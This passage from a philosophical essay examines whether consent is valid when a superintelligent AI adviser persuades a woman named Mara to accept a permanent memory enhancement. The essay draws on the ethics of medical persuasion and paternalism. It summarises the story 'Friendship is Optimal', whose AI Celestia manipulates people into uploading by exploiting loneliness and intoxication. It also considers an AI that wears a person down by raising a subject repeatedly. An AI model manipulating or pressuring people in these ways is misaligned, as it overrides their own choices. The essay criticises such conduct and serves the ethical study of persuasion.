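Therefore no yes that follows its argument is valid.

Premise 3 goes well beyond what the experiments found, but we can grant it for a much more capable system. Bromwich and Millum would qualify premise 1, because they think only illegitimate control invalidates consent. Nobody has a right to threaten or misinform Mara, but someone who argues honestly does neither. The skeptic can answer that complete control over an adult's decision about her own brain is illegitimate however the controller achieves it. This is reasonable, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2.

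Predicting an answer is different from controlling it. A woman may know for certain that her husband will turn down a job in another city, and the decision is still his. The skeptic will say that the AI does more than predict, because it can work out what Mara would say after each of a thousand possible conversations and then choose which one to have. That gives it the power to steer her, but it can have this power without using it.

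Suppose a doctor knows that a patient will agree to an operation unless he hears about a small risk of deafness. The doctor could get either answer by choosing what to say. He mentions the risk because the patient is entitled to know, and the patient refuses. The doctor knew the patient would refuse, yet the patient made the decision. The doctor would have mentioned the risk whichever answer he wanted.

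An unused plan to force someone's choice doesn't amount to control either. A guest might plan to break in if his host turns him away. If the host knows nothing about the plan and gladly invites him in, the invitation seems valid, because the guest never acted on the plan. Similarly, Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for a choice even if someone else stood ready to make him choose it, as long as that other person never had to step in.

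So if an open argument persuades Mara, the more manipulative conversations that the AI could have used but didn't do not invalidate her consent. She would still have good reason to object if she learned that the AI would have used them had she refused, because her refusal would then have counted for very little.

Premise 2 also has consequences the skeptic is unlikely to want. Mara had refused before the AI said anything, and the AI could have changed her mind. If it decided to leave her alone, premise 2 implies that it controlled her refusal too. Likewise, if she agreed to have a tooth filled and the AI could have talked her out of it but kept quiet, it would have controlled her agreement, and her consent to the dentist would be invalid just because a very persuasive machine existed.

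The skeptic might reply that a refusal doesn't need to be valid, since the surgeon has no permission without a valid yes. This explains why Mara's refusal would still bind the surgeon, but it doesn't answer the dentist case. The skeptic also has to give up the idea that her refusal was any more her own than her acceptance would be. If he limits premise 2 to cases in which the AI spoke, he concedes that it matters whether the AI used its power, and then it must also matter how the AI used it.

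### Whether her answer depends on the facts

A better test of control is whether the AI would have argued differently if the facts or Mara's values had been different. If it would have argued for refusing, or not argued at all, its advice depends on what is true of her. A salesman who recommends his product to everyone fails this test.

Passing this test isn't enough, because a choice can fit Mara's values without being one she made, as when a friend buys her a coat. For the answer to be hers, her own judgment has to affect it. We can test this by asking whether she would still have said yes to the same argument from the AI if the facts had been different.

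Suppose the human and superhuman advocates from the earlier calculations could also argue for refusing. Each figure below is the chance that Mara accepts, and all are invented.

| Who argues, and for which side | If the enhancement suits her | If it doesn't suit her |
|---|---|---|
| Good human advocate, for accepting | 60% | 20% |
| Good human advocate, for refusing | 35% | 5% |
| Superhuman advocate, for accepting | 99% | 98% |
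| Superhuman advocate, for refusing | 2% | 1% |

With the human advocate, the chance that she says yes changes by 30 or 40 points depending on whether the enhancement suits her, and by 15 or 25 depending on which side he takes. With the superhuman advocate, it changes by one point depending on whether the enhancement suits her, and by 97 depending on which side the advocate takes. So the superhuman advocate arguably decides the matter, even if it always argues for the right side.

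The same superintelligence could produce very different figures with different methods. If it may use any true argument, its figures might match the superhuman advocate's. If it has to give Mara the full case on both sides and let her discuss it with other people, her answer might depend on the facts about as much as it does with the human advocate. So premise 3 could be true and Mara's yes still be valid, but only if the method the AI actually used left her able to reject a bad recommendation. Nobody knows whether even a full and open argument from a superintelligence would leave her able to do that. If such an argument would have persuaded her whether or not the enhancement suited her, the skeptic is right about her yes, though premise 2 is still false.

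Ordinary patients raise a difficulty for this test. Few of them could catch a confident mistake by their doctor, yet their consent usually counts. One explanation is that a patient who tells his doctor "I'll do whatever you think best" knows he is relying on her judgment and has decided to trust her. Mara could consent in the same way, by saying that she can't judge the argument but trusts the AI, perhaps because of its record. That agreement could be valid if she understood how much of the decision she was leaving to the AI. Her agreement is more troubling if she believes she has weighed the case herself when she would have accepted any case the AI made. The AI can prevent this misunderstanding by telling her how often its arguments persuade people of false claims.

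### An AI that needs people to say yes

In *Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 story by the writer Iceman, a games company builds an AI called Celestia to run an online world based on *My Little Pony*, and gives it the aim of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". As TV Tropes summarizes the plot, Celestia finds a way to move people's minds permanently into the game, which destroys their bodies. It may not coerce anyone, and it needs a person's spoken or written agreement before uploading them or altering their mind. Almost everyone on Earth eventually agrees.

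People agree to Celestia's bargain for very different reasons. Many of the first to agree are terminally ill, and may understand it well enough to consent. David is lonely, so Celestia dwells on his lack of success with women. Lars, who has made a lot of money from the game, agrees after a single virtual beer, and the story suggests that Celestia put a lot of alcohol into his blood. Under Celestia's rule, the right words count as consent even if the speaker is drunk or doesn't understand them.

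Lars's drunken yes is obviously invalid, but his next request is harder to judge. After a miserable first month in the game, he learns that Celestia can alter his mind so that he enjoys being a pony. He asks for the change and, once it is made, complains that Celestia could have spared him the month by arranging for him to want it. Celestia stares at him until he realizes that it did arrange for him to want it. Nothing suggests that he was drunk when he asked, and he got what he asked for, but Celestia had set up the circumstances that made him ask.

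Celestia adapts closely to each person's values. If Lars had been a different man, it would have used other words and given him a different month, but it would still have tried to upload him. Mara should therefore ask whether her adviser would have recommended refusing if her values had been different, not just whether it would have chosen another argument for accepting. The adviser we have described passes this test, because it recommends the enhancement only to people it predicts will want it on reflection.

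Celestia also benefits from pressure that nobody in particular applies. As people leave for the game, including those who do essential work, life outside gets worse. Some of the last to go may agree mainly because there is little left to stay for. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* discusses theories that compare a person's situation after a demand with some baseline, such as what she expected or had a right to. These people are worse off than they were before the game, but Celestia's offer is an improvement on the emptying town they now live in.

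Millum and Garnett (2020), in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries*, distinguish two senses of coercion. The first involves a threat to violate someone's rights, and it undermines consent. Nobody has a right to have her neighbors stay, so Celestia may not have coerced the latecomers in this sense. The second, "coercion as subjection", sets back a person's interests by subjecting her to somebody else's will, but her consent can still be valid. Mara could be coerced in this second sense if the AI had persuaded most of her colleagues to accept the enhancement and she then needed it to keep her job.

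Readers split about evenly over whether the story describes a utopia or a horrifying dystopia, according to *MLP*, an essay on *My Little Pony* and its fans. They disagree about how good life in the game would be, but even a wonderful life there would not make Lars's first yes any better as consent.

The last man on Earth never agrees, and Celestia lets him die as a human. The rule therefore protects him, and even an AI this persuasive does not have complete power over everyone. But the rule protects few others, because Celestia needs people's agreement to reach its goal and works to get it. Mara's adviser gains nothing from the procedure. Even so, its developers could give it a similar motive by rewarding it whenever people choose what it recommended, so they would do better not to reward it for her agreement.

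### A life she has not lived

Even if the AI tells Mara everything it can, she won't know what it is like to have the enhanced mind. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) illustrates this problem with an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that they love their new lives, but that no human can understand what it is like. Nobody can change back. Paul calls such an experience transformative because it both teaches a person something she can learn only by having it and changes what she cares about. She can't choose by imagining how much she would enjoy each life, because she can't imagine one of them, and the person living it would have different preferences.

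The AI can tell Mara how many names she would remember, what people like her did after the procedure, and how many reversed it. It can't put into words what remembering so much would feel like. It might offer a comparison, such as suddenly understanding a language that had always been noise. Mara has nothing to check the comparison against, so the AI would be choosing much of what she thinks she is agreeing to. She may also find it far more vivid than the statistics and mistake it for knowledge. The AI should tell her that this is only a comparison, and also give her an unattractive comparison that fits the facts equally well.

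Several philosophers think Paul makes the problem look harder than it is. Richard Pettigrew treats it as ordinary uncertainty. Mara doesn't know how much she would value the enhanced life, but she can use evidence from people like her to give each possible value a probability. Suppose she rates her present life at 7 out of 10. If the evidence suggests a 70 percent chance that she would rate the enhanced life at 9 and a 30 percent chance that she would rate it at 3, its expected rating is 7.2, slightly higher than her present life's. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can also rely on testimony. A woman may have good reason to believe that having a child would be good for her because a friend who knows her well says so, even though she can't imagine what it would be like.

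Paul answers that a person who chooses only by other people's reports is no longer deciding from her own point of view. The calculation has this problem too, because the ratings of 9 came from enhanced people, whose standards Mara may not accept as her own. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

None of this makes Mara's yes invalid. If consent required knowing what an experience is like, nobody could consent to a first pregnancy. On Bromwich and Millum's account, the missing knowledge doesn't undermine consent in such cases because nobody hid it. But the AI can't claim to have informed Mara about the part of the choice that may matter most. In answer to Paul's question, Mara could also refuse simply because she doesn't want to find out who she would become. The AI could correct her beliefs about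 the procedure without giving her any reason to want to find out.

### Waiting, trying it out and asking for more

The clinic could wait six months and accept Mara's yes only if she repeats it without having discussed the subject with the AI in between. By then, a lonely evening or a wish to please the AI should matter much less. Much of the AI's persuasive effect may also have worn off, as it did in the experiments on policy opinions. If Mara never replies, the clinic should treat that as a refusal.

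Waiting won't give Mara a fact that the AI left out or remove a false belief that has settled in. An AI that knew about the delay could also choose arguments that would still persuade her afterward. She may also forget a good reason, such as why the figures on regret reassured her, and her doubts may then return with no better basis than before. She could guard against this by writing down the best points on both sides in her own words and rereading them before she answers.

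A trial would let Mara learn things she could not learn from any argument. The existing year for reversal is a poor trial because the enhancement becomes permanent unless the enhanced Mara acts to reverse it. The clinic could offer a separate six-month trial, after which surgeons would reverse the enhancement. Her agreement to the trial would not cover a permanent change. She would live for a while as she was before, then decide with her old mind and some memory of both lives.

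The enhanced Mara may refuse the reversal. She would be a competent adult, so the rule that protects her first refusal would also forbid surgeons to operate on her by force, whatever she signed earlier. A trial that needs surgery to end it therefore fails if she comes to like the enhancement, which is when the procedure may have shaped her judgment most. A drug that wore off would avoid this problem, if such a drug could produce a similar effect.

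Her return might not put her back where she started, though. After months with a much stronger memory, Mara may find her own mind painfully dull and ask for the enhancement to escape that feeling, as Lars asked to be changed after his miserable month. She should wait until the disappointment has passed. The AI might also find it easier to persuade her to try the enhancement than to accept it for good, and then count on her not wanting to give it up. The clinic should therefore check her consent to the trial as well, though it can be less strict if stopping would restore her.

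Because the change is permanent, the clinic has good reason to require more than a signature. The surgeon could ask Mara to explain the strongest reason against the procedure and why it no longer persuades her. She could also talk to an independent doctor who hasn't discussed her with the AI. These steps would catch ordinary misunderstandings, but an AI that could win her agreement could probably also prepare her for an interview. The surgeon would learn more from evidence that doesn't depend on her answers, such as a full record of her conversations with the AI and tests of how often its method persuades people of false conclusions.

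The clinic could also ask for too much. If nothing Mara said could satisfy the clinic, it would be treating her as incompetent because of whom she had talked to. People have children or move abroad after a spouse has spent years persuading them, and nobody makes them pass a test first.

A stricter check might prevent some mistaken enhancements, but it might also turn away people whom the enhancement would suit. In an invented example, 100 people agree to the enhancement after talking to the AI, and it suits 80 of them. The check passes 90 percent of those 80 and 40 percent of the other 20, so 72 people go ahead rightly and 8 by mistake, compared with 20 by mistake without the check. It also turns away 8 people whom the enhancement would have suited, though they can apply again.

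## Whether to argue with someone who has not asked

Suppose the AI meets all the earlier objections. Its argument is sound, it gives Mara both sides, it doesn't wait for a weak moment, and her answer would depend on the facts. If she agreed, the surgeon could rely on her consent. But she has already said no, and she never asked what the AI thought. One morning, while helping her plan a trip, it tells her it thinks she was wrong to refuse the enhancement.

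Many people would resent an argument they had not asked for, even if it later proved useful. Their resentment may only be hurt pride, but some philosophers think that an unrequested argument can wrong a person even when the argument has no flaws.

### Reasons that express distrust

Philosophers usually contrast giving someone reasons with paternalism, which means replacing her judgment with one's own for her good. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving reasons can itself be paternalistic. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, retells Tsai's main example. Peter's daughter Claire has offers from law schools and philosophy PhD programs, and a month to choose. Peter doubts that she will consider everything she should and thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake. That same evening, he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials,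 and makes clear that he wants her to choose law. He isn't open to her changing his mind.

On Tsai's account, someone who offers reasons acts paternalistically if he:

- is motivated by concern for the other person and distrust of her ability to gather and weigh reasons;
- conveys this distrust to her; and
- deprives her of a chance to work through the reasons independently.

Everything Peter tells Claire may be true and relevant, but she could have found much of it herself. Her decision would then have been more fully her own work, even if it had been the same.

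The AI clearly distrusts Mara's judgment to some extent, since it thinks she would decide differently if she reflected longer. She will probably notice this when it brings up a decision she has already made. It is less clear whether the AI intrudes on her deliberation, because Mara had weeks to think and reached a conclusion, while Claire was still deciding. The AI didn't cut Mara's thinking short, but it may take away her chance to reconsider on her own later.

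Tsai also distinguishes distrusting someone's judgment from distrusting her will. In Galley's example, a family confronts an alcoholic because they doubt that he will look after himself, but they trust him to see the problem once they explain it. *Beneficent Persuasion* (Swindell, McGuire and Halpern, 2010) discusses patients whose decisions go against their own long-term goals. A doctor can remind such patients of those goals. Mara acted on her own judgment, and her refusal fits the goals she has now, so the AI can't claim to be only helping her do what she already wants.

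### Her will and her inquiry

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, accepts that giving someone reasons can be objectionably paternalistic but disagrees about why. It argues that the main wrong is acting against the person's will, rather than undermining the value of her life.

If Mara would be glad to hear from an AI that has a low opinion of her judgment, it would not be acting against her will by arguing with her, though she might still find its opinion insulting. If she had told it to drop the subject, continuing would wrong her even if it admired her judgment. The AI can find out what she wants by asking, but she can't easily check its motives.

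But Mara has only refused the procedure. Turning down a job doesn't mean refusing to discuss it with friends. Until she says whether she wants the conversation, the AI can only predict her answer, and she hasn't invited the conversation even if the AI predicts that she would welcome it.

In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic. Roughly, this means that the speaker interferes in a person's inquiry to improve that person's beliefs or understanding. The AI could have contributed to Mara's inquiry while she was still deciding, but now that she has declined, it would be reopening an inquiry she had closed. To be paternalistic in Bondy's sense, it would also have to want her to understand the choice better, and not just to accept. If it would consider the conversation a failure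 when she understood everything and still refused, her understanding is not its main aim.

Bondy also thinks that Tsai's central case falls short of ideal rational persuasion. Galley makes a similar point by changing the details. Suppose Peter thinks only that Claire may have missed one article, mentions it tentatively and listens to her reply. He still distrusts her judgment a little, but nobody could persuade anyone without some distrust, because a speaker who thought his listener had already weighed everything correctly would have no reason to speak.

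The AI can easily avoid most of Peter's faults by being brief and tentative, but it may find it harder to be open to Mara's reasons. It may already have predicted and allowed for everything she could say, in which case it would be listening only to be polite. It should therefore tell her at the start what she could say that would change its mind. If nothing would, it is treating her much as Peter treats Claire, even if its evidence is much better.

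### Silence that insults

Saying nothing can also be disrespectful. Galley imagines David, a professor on his way to give a lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets a pregnant waitress, Rebecca. She believes the science on vaccines is part of a government plot and intends to refuse all vaccines for her child. David has the evidence ready but decides she is incapable of weighing it, so he doesn't try to persuade her.

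Galley thinks David treats Rebecca paternalistically, because he substitutes his own judgment of her abilities for hers and treats her as something to manage. In Galley's view, David should instead assume that she has made a reasoning mistake she could correct if someone gave her the right reasons. Persuading people, on this view, is a way of recognizing them as rational agents. Galley concludes that we have a prima facie obligation, which other considerations can override, not to forgo persuasion because we distrust someone's capacity to judge.

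An AI that stayed silent because it thought argument would only confuse Mara would insult her in the same way. But Galley accepts silence for other reasons, such as lacking good evidence or thinking that two worldviews are too different for argument to help. David may even owe it to Rebecca not to argue with her at her workplace, though he could reasonably do so if she came to his lecture. Mara's adviser is with her at home and at work, so her presence does not show that she wants to hear its views, as attending a lecture would.

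Galley's argument therefore allows the AI to stay silent because Mara has closed the subject, but not because it thinks she couldn't follow its argument. His cases also concern moral and political beliefs, which often affect other people. Unlike Rebecca, who is deciding for a child, Mara is deciding mainly for herself.

### When the speaker really does reason better

Peter's distrust of Claire is easy to resent because he may be wrong about her, but the AI is right that it reasons better than Mara. Fleisje (2023) points out in *Paternalistic persuasion* that doctors usually know more about medicine than their patients, so a doctor's belief that her medical judgment is superior can't be what makes her paternalistic. Likewise, Mara has little reason to feel insulted if the AI tells her that she misread a surgical statistic.

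But, as with rational manipulation, Mara can be less capable than the AI and still be able to decide for herself. A chess master walking through a park may see mistakes on every board. He is right that the players are weak, but it would still be rude to lean over and correct their moves, because it isn't his game.

Whether deference is a problem also depends on the subject. Galley sees nothing wrong with deferring to a botanist about plants, or to a gas station attendant about the way to the main road. He is more worried about deference on beliefs that shape who a person is, such as those about family or career, because people have reason to work these out for themselves. Mara's belief that the enhanced person would not be her is clearly of this kind. The AI does not form her view for her just by being good at predicting it.

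An accurate argument can also disturb something that matters to her. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, discusses beliefs that people hold largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a community, and that they or others take as a sign of good judgment. He thinks many political beliefs and some others are like this. He argues that anyone trying to change such a belief must deal with those personal reasons in one of three ways, each of which is disrespectful unless something removes or outweighs the disrespect.

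Mara's view of the enhancement might be such a belief, if it helps her feel content with an ordinary memory and she is proud of having thought it through. An AI that ignores this is insensitive. If it tells her that she refused mainly to protect her contentment, it is uncivil, even if it is right. If it plans its argument around her contentment without telling her, it manipulates her.

Gentle questions don't necessarily avoid the problem. Marshall describes canvassers who ask voters to recall being judged for being different, and then to relate this to the experience of transgender people. The canvassers listen without judging and try to get the voters to state the implications themselves. These ten-minute conversations have shifted opinions by several percentage points for months. Marshall thinks the cause may justify the method, but he objects that the canvassers appear open-minded when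 they are not. An AI that asked Mara friendly questions while aiming at a particular answer would have the same fault. Marshall sees nothing manipulative in a conversation that aims only to understand her, provided the curiosity is sincere.

Marshall separates factors that remove disrespect from those that only outweigh it. Fully informed consent can remove it, and a trusting relationship often helps, particularly between friends who have corrected each other's mistakes before. Good consequences usually only outweigh it, so the speaker may still owe an apology. If the AI decides that the stakes justify speaking unasked, it may owe Mara one even if it was right, and it should not expect her to be grateful. The AI's relationship with Mara gives it some license to speak, but less than a friend would have, because she can rarely correct it in return.

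### Doctors who argue with their patients

An argument from medical ethics is more favorable to the AI's conduct. Savulescu (1995), in *Rational non-interventional paternalism*, argues that doctors should go beyond providing facts by forming an all-things-considered view of what is best for the patient and arguing rationally for it, without imposing it. He reasons that practicing medicine already involves value judgments, and that patients can make choices that rest on mistaken values and fail to express their autonomy. A doctor who only lists the risks for such a patient shows him little respect.

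Savulescu's model fits the open argument almost exactly, since the AI would form a view of Mara's good, defend it and leave the decision to her. But Madder, writing as an anesthetist in *Existential autonomy*, argues that the model threatens autonomy by undermining the importance of the patient's own choice. Madder accepts that doctors should say which course is medically best, but thinks that beyond that they should help patients choose. Since Mara is healthy, there is no medically best course for the AI to recommend, so on this view it has much less to say.

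*Evidence-Based Persuasion* (Shaw and Elger, 2013) defends persuasion as an essential part of medicine and distinguishes three types. Removing a patient's biases is always mandatory. Recommending a course of action with reasons and evidence is usually permissible but sometimes inappropriate. Creating new biases is impermissible except in rare cases.

The duty to remove biases could justify a lot of argument with Mara, depending on what counts as a bias. If she believes that one in two people regret the procedure, she has made an error that the AI can correct in a sentence. If she prefers the mind she has because it is hers, the AI might call this a status quo bias, but the preference may simply be one of her values. An AI that could classify any refusal it disagreed with as biased would have a duty to argue with everyone who refused. Science-Based Medicine's *Two Viewpoints* lists steps for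 ethical persuasion that start with removing bias and finding out what the patient autonomously wants. The AI could follow these steps by asking Mara why she refused before it decides that she needs correcting.

Fleisje is more critical of what happens when patients resist. She reviewed about 200 video-recorded encounters at a Norwegian hospital and found ten in which the patient was reluctant to follow the doctor's suggestion. In one, a patient facing a kidney stone operation wanted general anesthesia because he dreaded the needle for a spinal block and didn't want to be awake. The doctor listened to his fears and offered sedatives and pain relief, but kept arguing for the spinal block. When he asked again about general anesthesia, she said it would stop his breathing, which was "actually scary in itself". He hesitantly agreed to the spinal block.

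Fleisje distinguishes convincing a patient, which changes what he wants, from persuading him, which gets him to agree without changing what he wants. Most philosophers use "rational persuasion" for something closer to her "convincing", which she generally doesn't consider paternalistic. She objects to one case of persuading because the doctor refused to accept the patient's preference as decisive, so he may have undergone a treatment he still didn't want. She allows that persuading is sometimes justified, and admits that the distinction is blurred in practice and that a doctor can't know for certain which of the two she has done. In another encounter, a cancer patient seemed to accept the doctor's reasons for a different drug, but added that the doctor was the one with the competence and experience. If Mara says the same to the AI, it should ask whether she now wants the enhancement or has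 only stopped objecting to it.

Even if Savulescu is right about doctors, his argument supports the AI less strongly. Patients usually go to a doctor for help with a problem, whereas Mara didn't consult the AI about enhancement. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* suggests that persuasion is easier to justify when a behavior carries greater risks or affects other people more, and harder when the balance of its benefits and harms is uncertain. Mara's refusal endangers nobody, and at worst she misses out on a benefit. *Ethical considerations if doctors persuade patients* reports that patients have mixed views. Some oppose persuasion whatever the benefits, while the older women in the research were much more willing to accept it if ignoring the doctor's advice could lead to significant harm.

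### An adviser that is always there

Even a stubborn doctor gets tired, forgets who said what, and has to see other patients and go home. These limits protect people who don't want to argue with her. Mara's adviser has none of them, so it can bring up the enhancement every day for forty years and answer every objection as patiently as it did the first time.

Suppose that each time the AI raises enhancement with Mara, there is an independent 3 percent chance that she gives in because she is tired of the subject. If the AI raises it monthly for a year, the chance that she gives in at least once is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31 percent. With weekly conversations, the chance is about 79 percent. She could give in this way even if every conversation were honest and balanced. The clinic might catch some of these mistakes by asking her again later, but she shouldn't have to refuse fifty-two times for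 her refusal to count if accepting once would be enough.

She also can't easily avoid the AI. She can stay away from a friend who keeps bringing up surgery, but the AI manages her calendar and helps with her work. Once she knows its opinion, she may take even a reminder of a forgotten name as a comment on her memory. The AI can't entirely prevent this, which gives it a reason to be careful about disclosing its opinion.

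On the other hand, the AI is always available, so it can wait for Mara to start the conversation. A doctor with twenty minutes before an operation has some excuse for pressing her case, but the AI has none while the clinic's offer remains open.

### Four policies for Mara

If the AI never raises the subject, Mara doesn't have to hear judgments about her decision that she didn't ask for, and it can't wear her down by repeating itself. The main risk is that she never learns something she would have wanted to know. She may also take its silence as approval. The AI can prevent this by telling her that it doesn't volunteer opinions on personal decisions. It could still pressure her through hints, for example by repeatedly sending her articles about memory.

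The AI could instead offer once to explain why it sees her decision differently, and promise not to bring it up again if she says no. Her refusal of the procedure did not settle whether she wanted to discuss it, and the offer lets her decide. But the offer itself reveals that the AI disagrees, and curiosity may make it hard to decline. She also has to answer without knowing what she would be turning down, though the AI could tell her whether it has a fact she may have missed or only weighs the same facts differently. Repeating the offer with nothing new to add is a form of pressure, and so is continuing to explain after she has asked it to stop.

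If the AI answers only when asked, Mara sets the pace, but she may never think of the right question. The AI also needs to be careful about what counts as asking. If she asks how long recovery takes, she hasn't invited it to reopen the whole decision, though she is entitled to an honest answer if she asks whether it thinks she was right. The AI begins to press her when its answers regularly go beyond her questions, or when each answer ends by inviting another question.

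If the AI returns whenever new evidence appears, it keeps Mara from relying on an outdated decision. If surgeons learned to reverse the enhancement after ten years, for example, she might have one less reason for caution. But an AI that reads every study will find new evidence almost daily, and could use it as an excuse to keep arguing. *Respectful persuasion is a relay race not a solo sprint* (Naked Capitalism, 2023) describes the "illusory truth effect", in which repeated exposure makes even false statements seem true. To limit these risks, the AI should return only with evidence that bears on a reason Mara has given, because otherwise it is no longer informing her. A rise in the satisfaction rate from 95 to 96 percent wouldn't qualify. The AI should also report unfavorable findings as readily as favorable ones.

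Under any of these policies, Mara needs an answer that ends the discussion. The patient who feared the needle didn't seem to have one, since the doctor met each refusal with another reason. The AI should probably offer once, answer when asked, and raise the subject again only for a change as important as the ten-year reversal. Someone who dislikes even a single offer could reasonably choose to have the AI stay silent, most easily by telling it beforehand.

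### Asking in advance not to hear the argument

Mara might turn down the clinic and tell the AI never to argue with her about enhancement. If her informed consent can keep an argument from being disrespectful, her explicit request not to argue should make arguing much harder to justify, and the AI could no longer say that it didn't know what she wanted.

Mara's request for silence doesn't have to be wise to bind the AI. Marshall takes from Kant the idea that respect for people's agency usually forbids interference even when they are failing themselves, as someone might by watching kitten videos every weekend. Mara doesn't know what she would miss by not hearing the AI, but she may also not know what she would miss by refusing the procedure, and that refusal binds the clinic even if it rests on ignorance. A request for silence is also easier to reverse, because she can ask the AI what it thinks.

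A person who asks the AI not to bring up enhancement may have been thinking only of nagging, so the AI should ask what she wants the request to cover. She might not want to hear arguments but still want to know if the clinic is about to withdraw its offer. Telling her only the deadline would let her reconsider without telling her what to conclude.

Mara should always be able to withdraw her request not to hear the argument. If she could make the request permanent, her earlier decision would stop her from consulting the AI when she later wanted its advice. But the AI must not argue for withdrawing the request or get her sister to raise the subject. Mara could also set a delay of a few days between withdrawing the request and hearing the argument, so that she wouldn't hear it just because of one lonely evening.

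The hardest case is when the AI discovers a reason that Mara would want to hear if she knew about it. If she had not asked the AI to keep quiet, withholding it could be disrespectful, particularly if the AI doubted that she could handle it. Since she did ask, the AI might argue that a better-informed Mara would want it to speak. But it could say this whenever it wanted to break its promise, because it would want to speak only when it had something it thought she would value. It would be replacing her actual wish about the conversation with an idealized one. Talking to her was supposed to be better than operating on her without consent because talking did not override her wishes in this way.

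A written note might reduce the downside of keeping the promise. If Mara agrees, the AI could set out its reasons once, along with the case against them, and leave the note where she can open it at any time. It couldn't adapt the note to her mood on the day she read it, and it wouldn't mention the note again. If she doesn't want a note, the AI should not write one. She may then miss a reason that would have changed her mind, and she might blame the AI if she discovers it years later. The AI could truthfully answer that it kept silent because she asked it to, and that she could have changed her instructions at any time.
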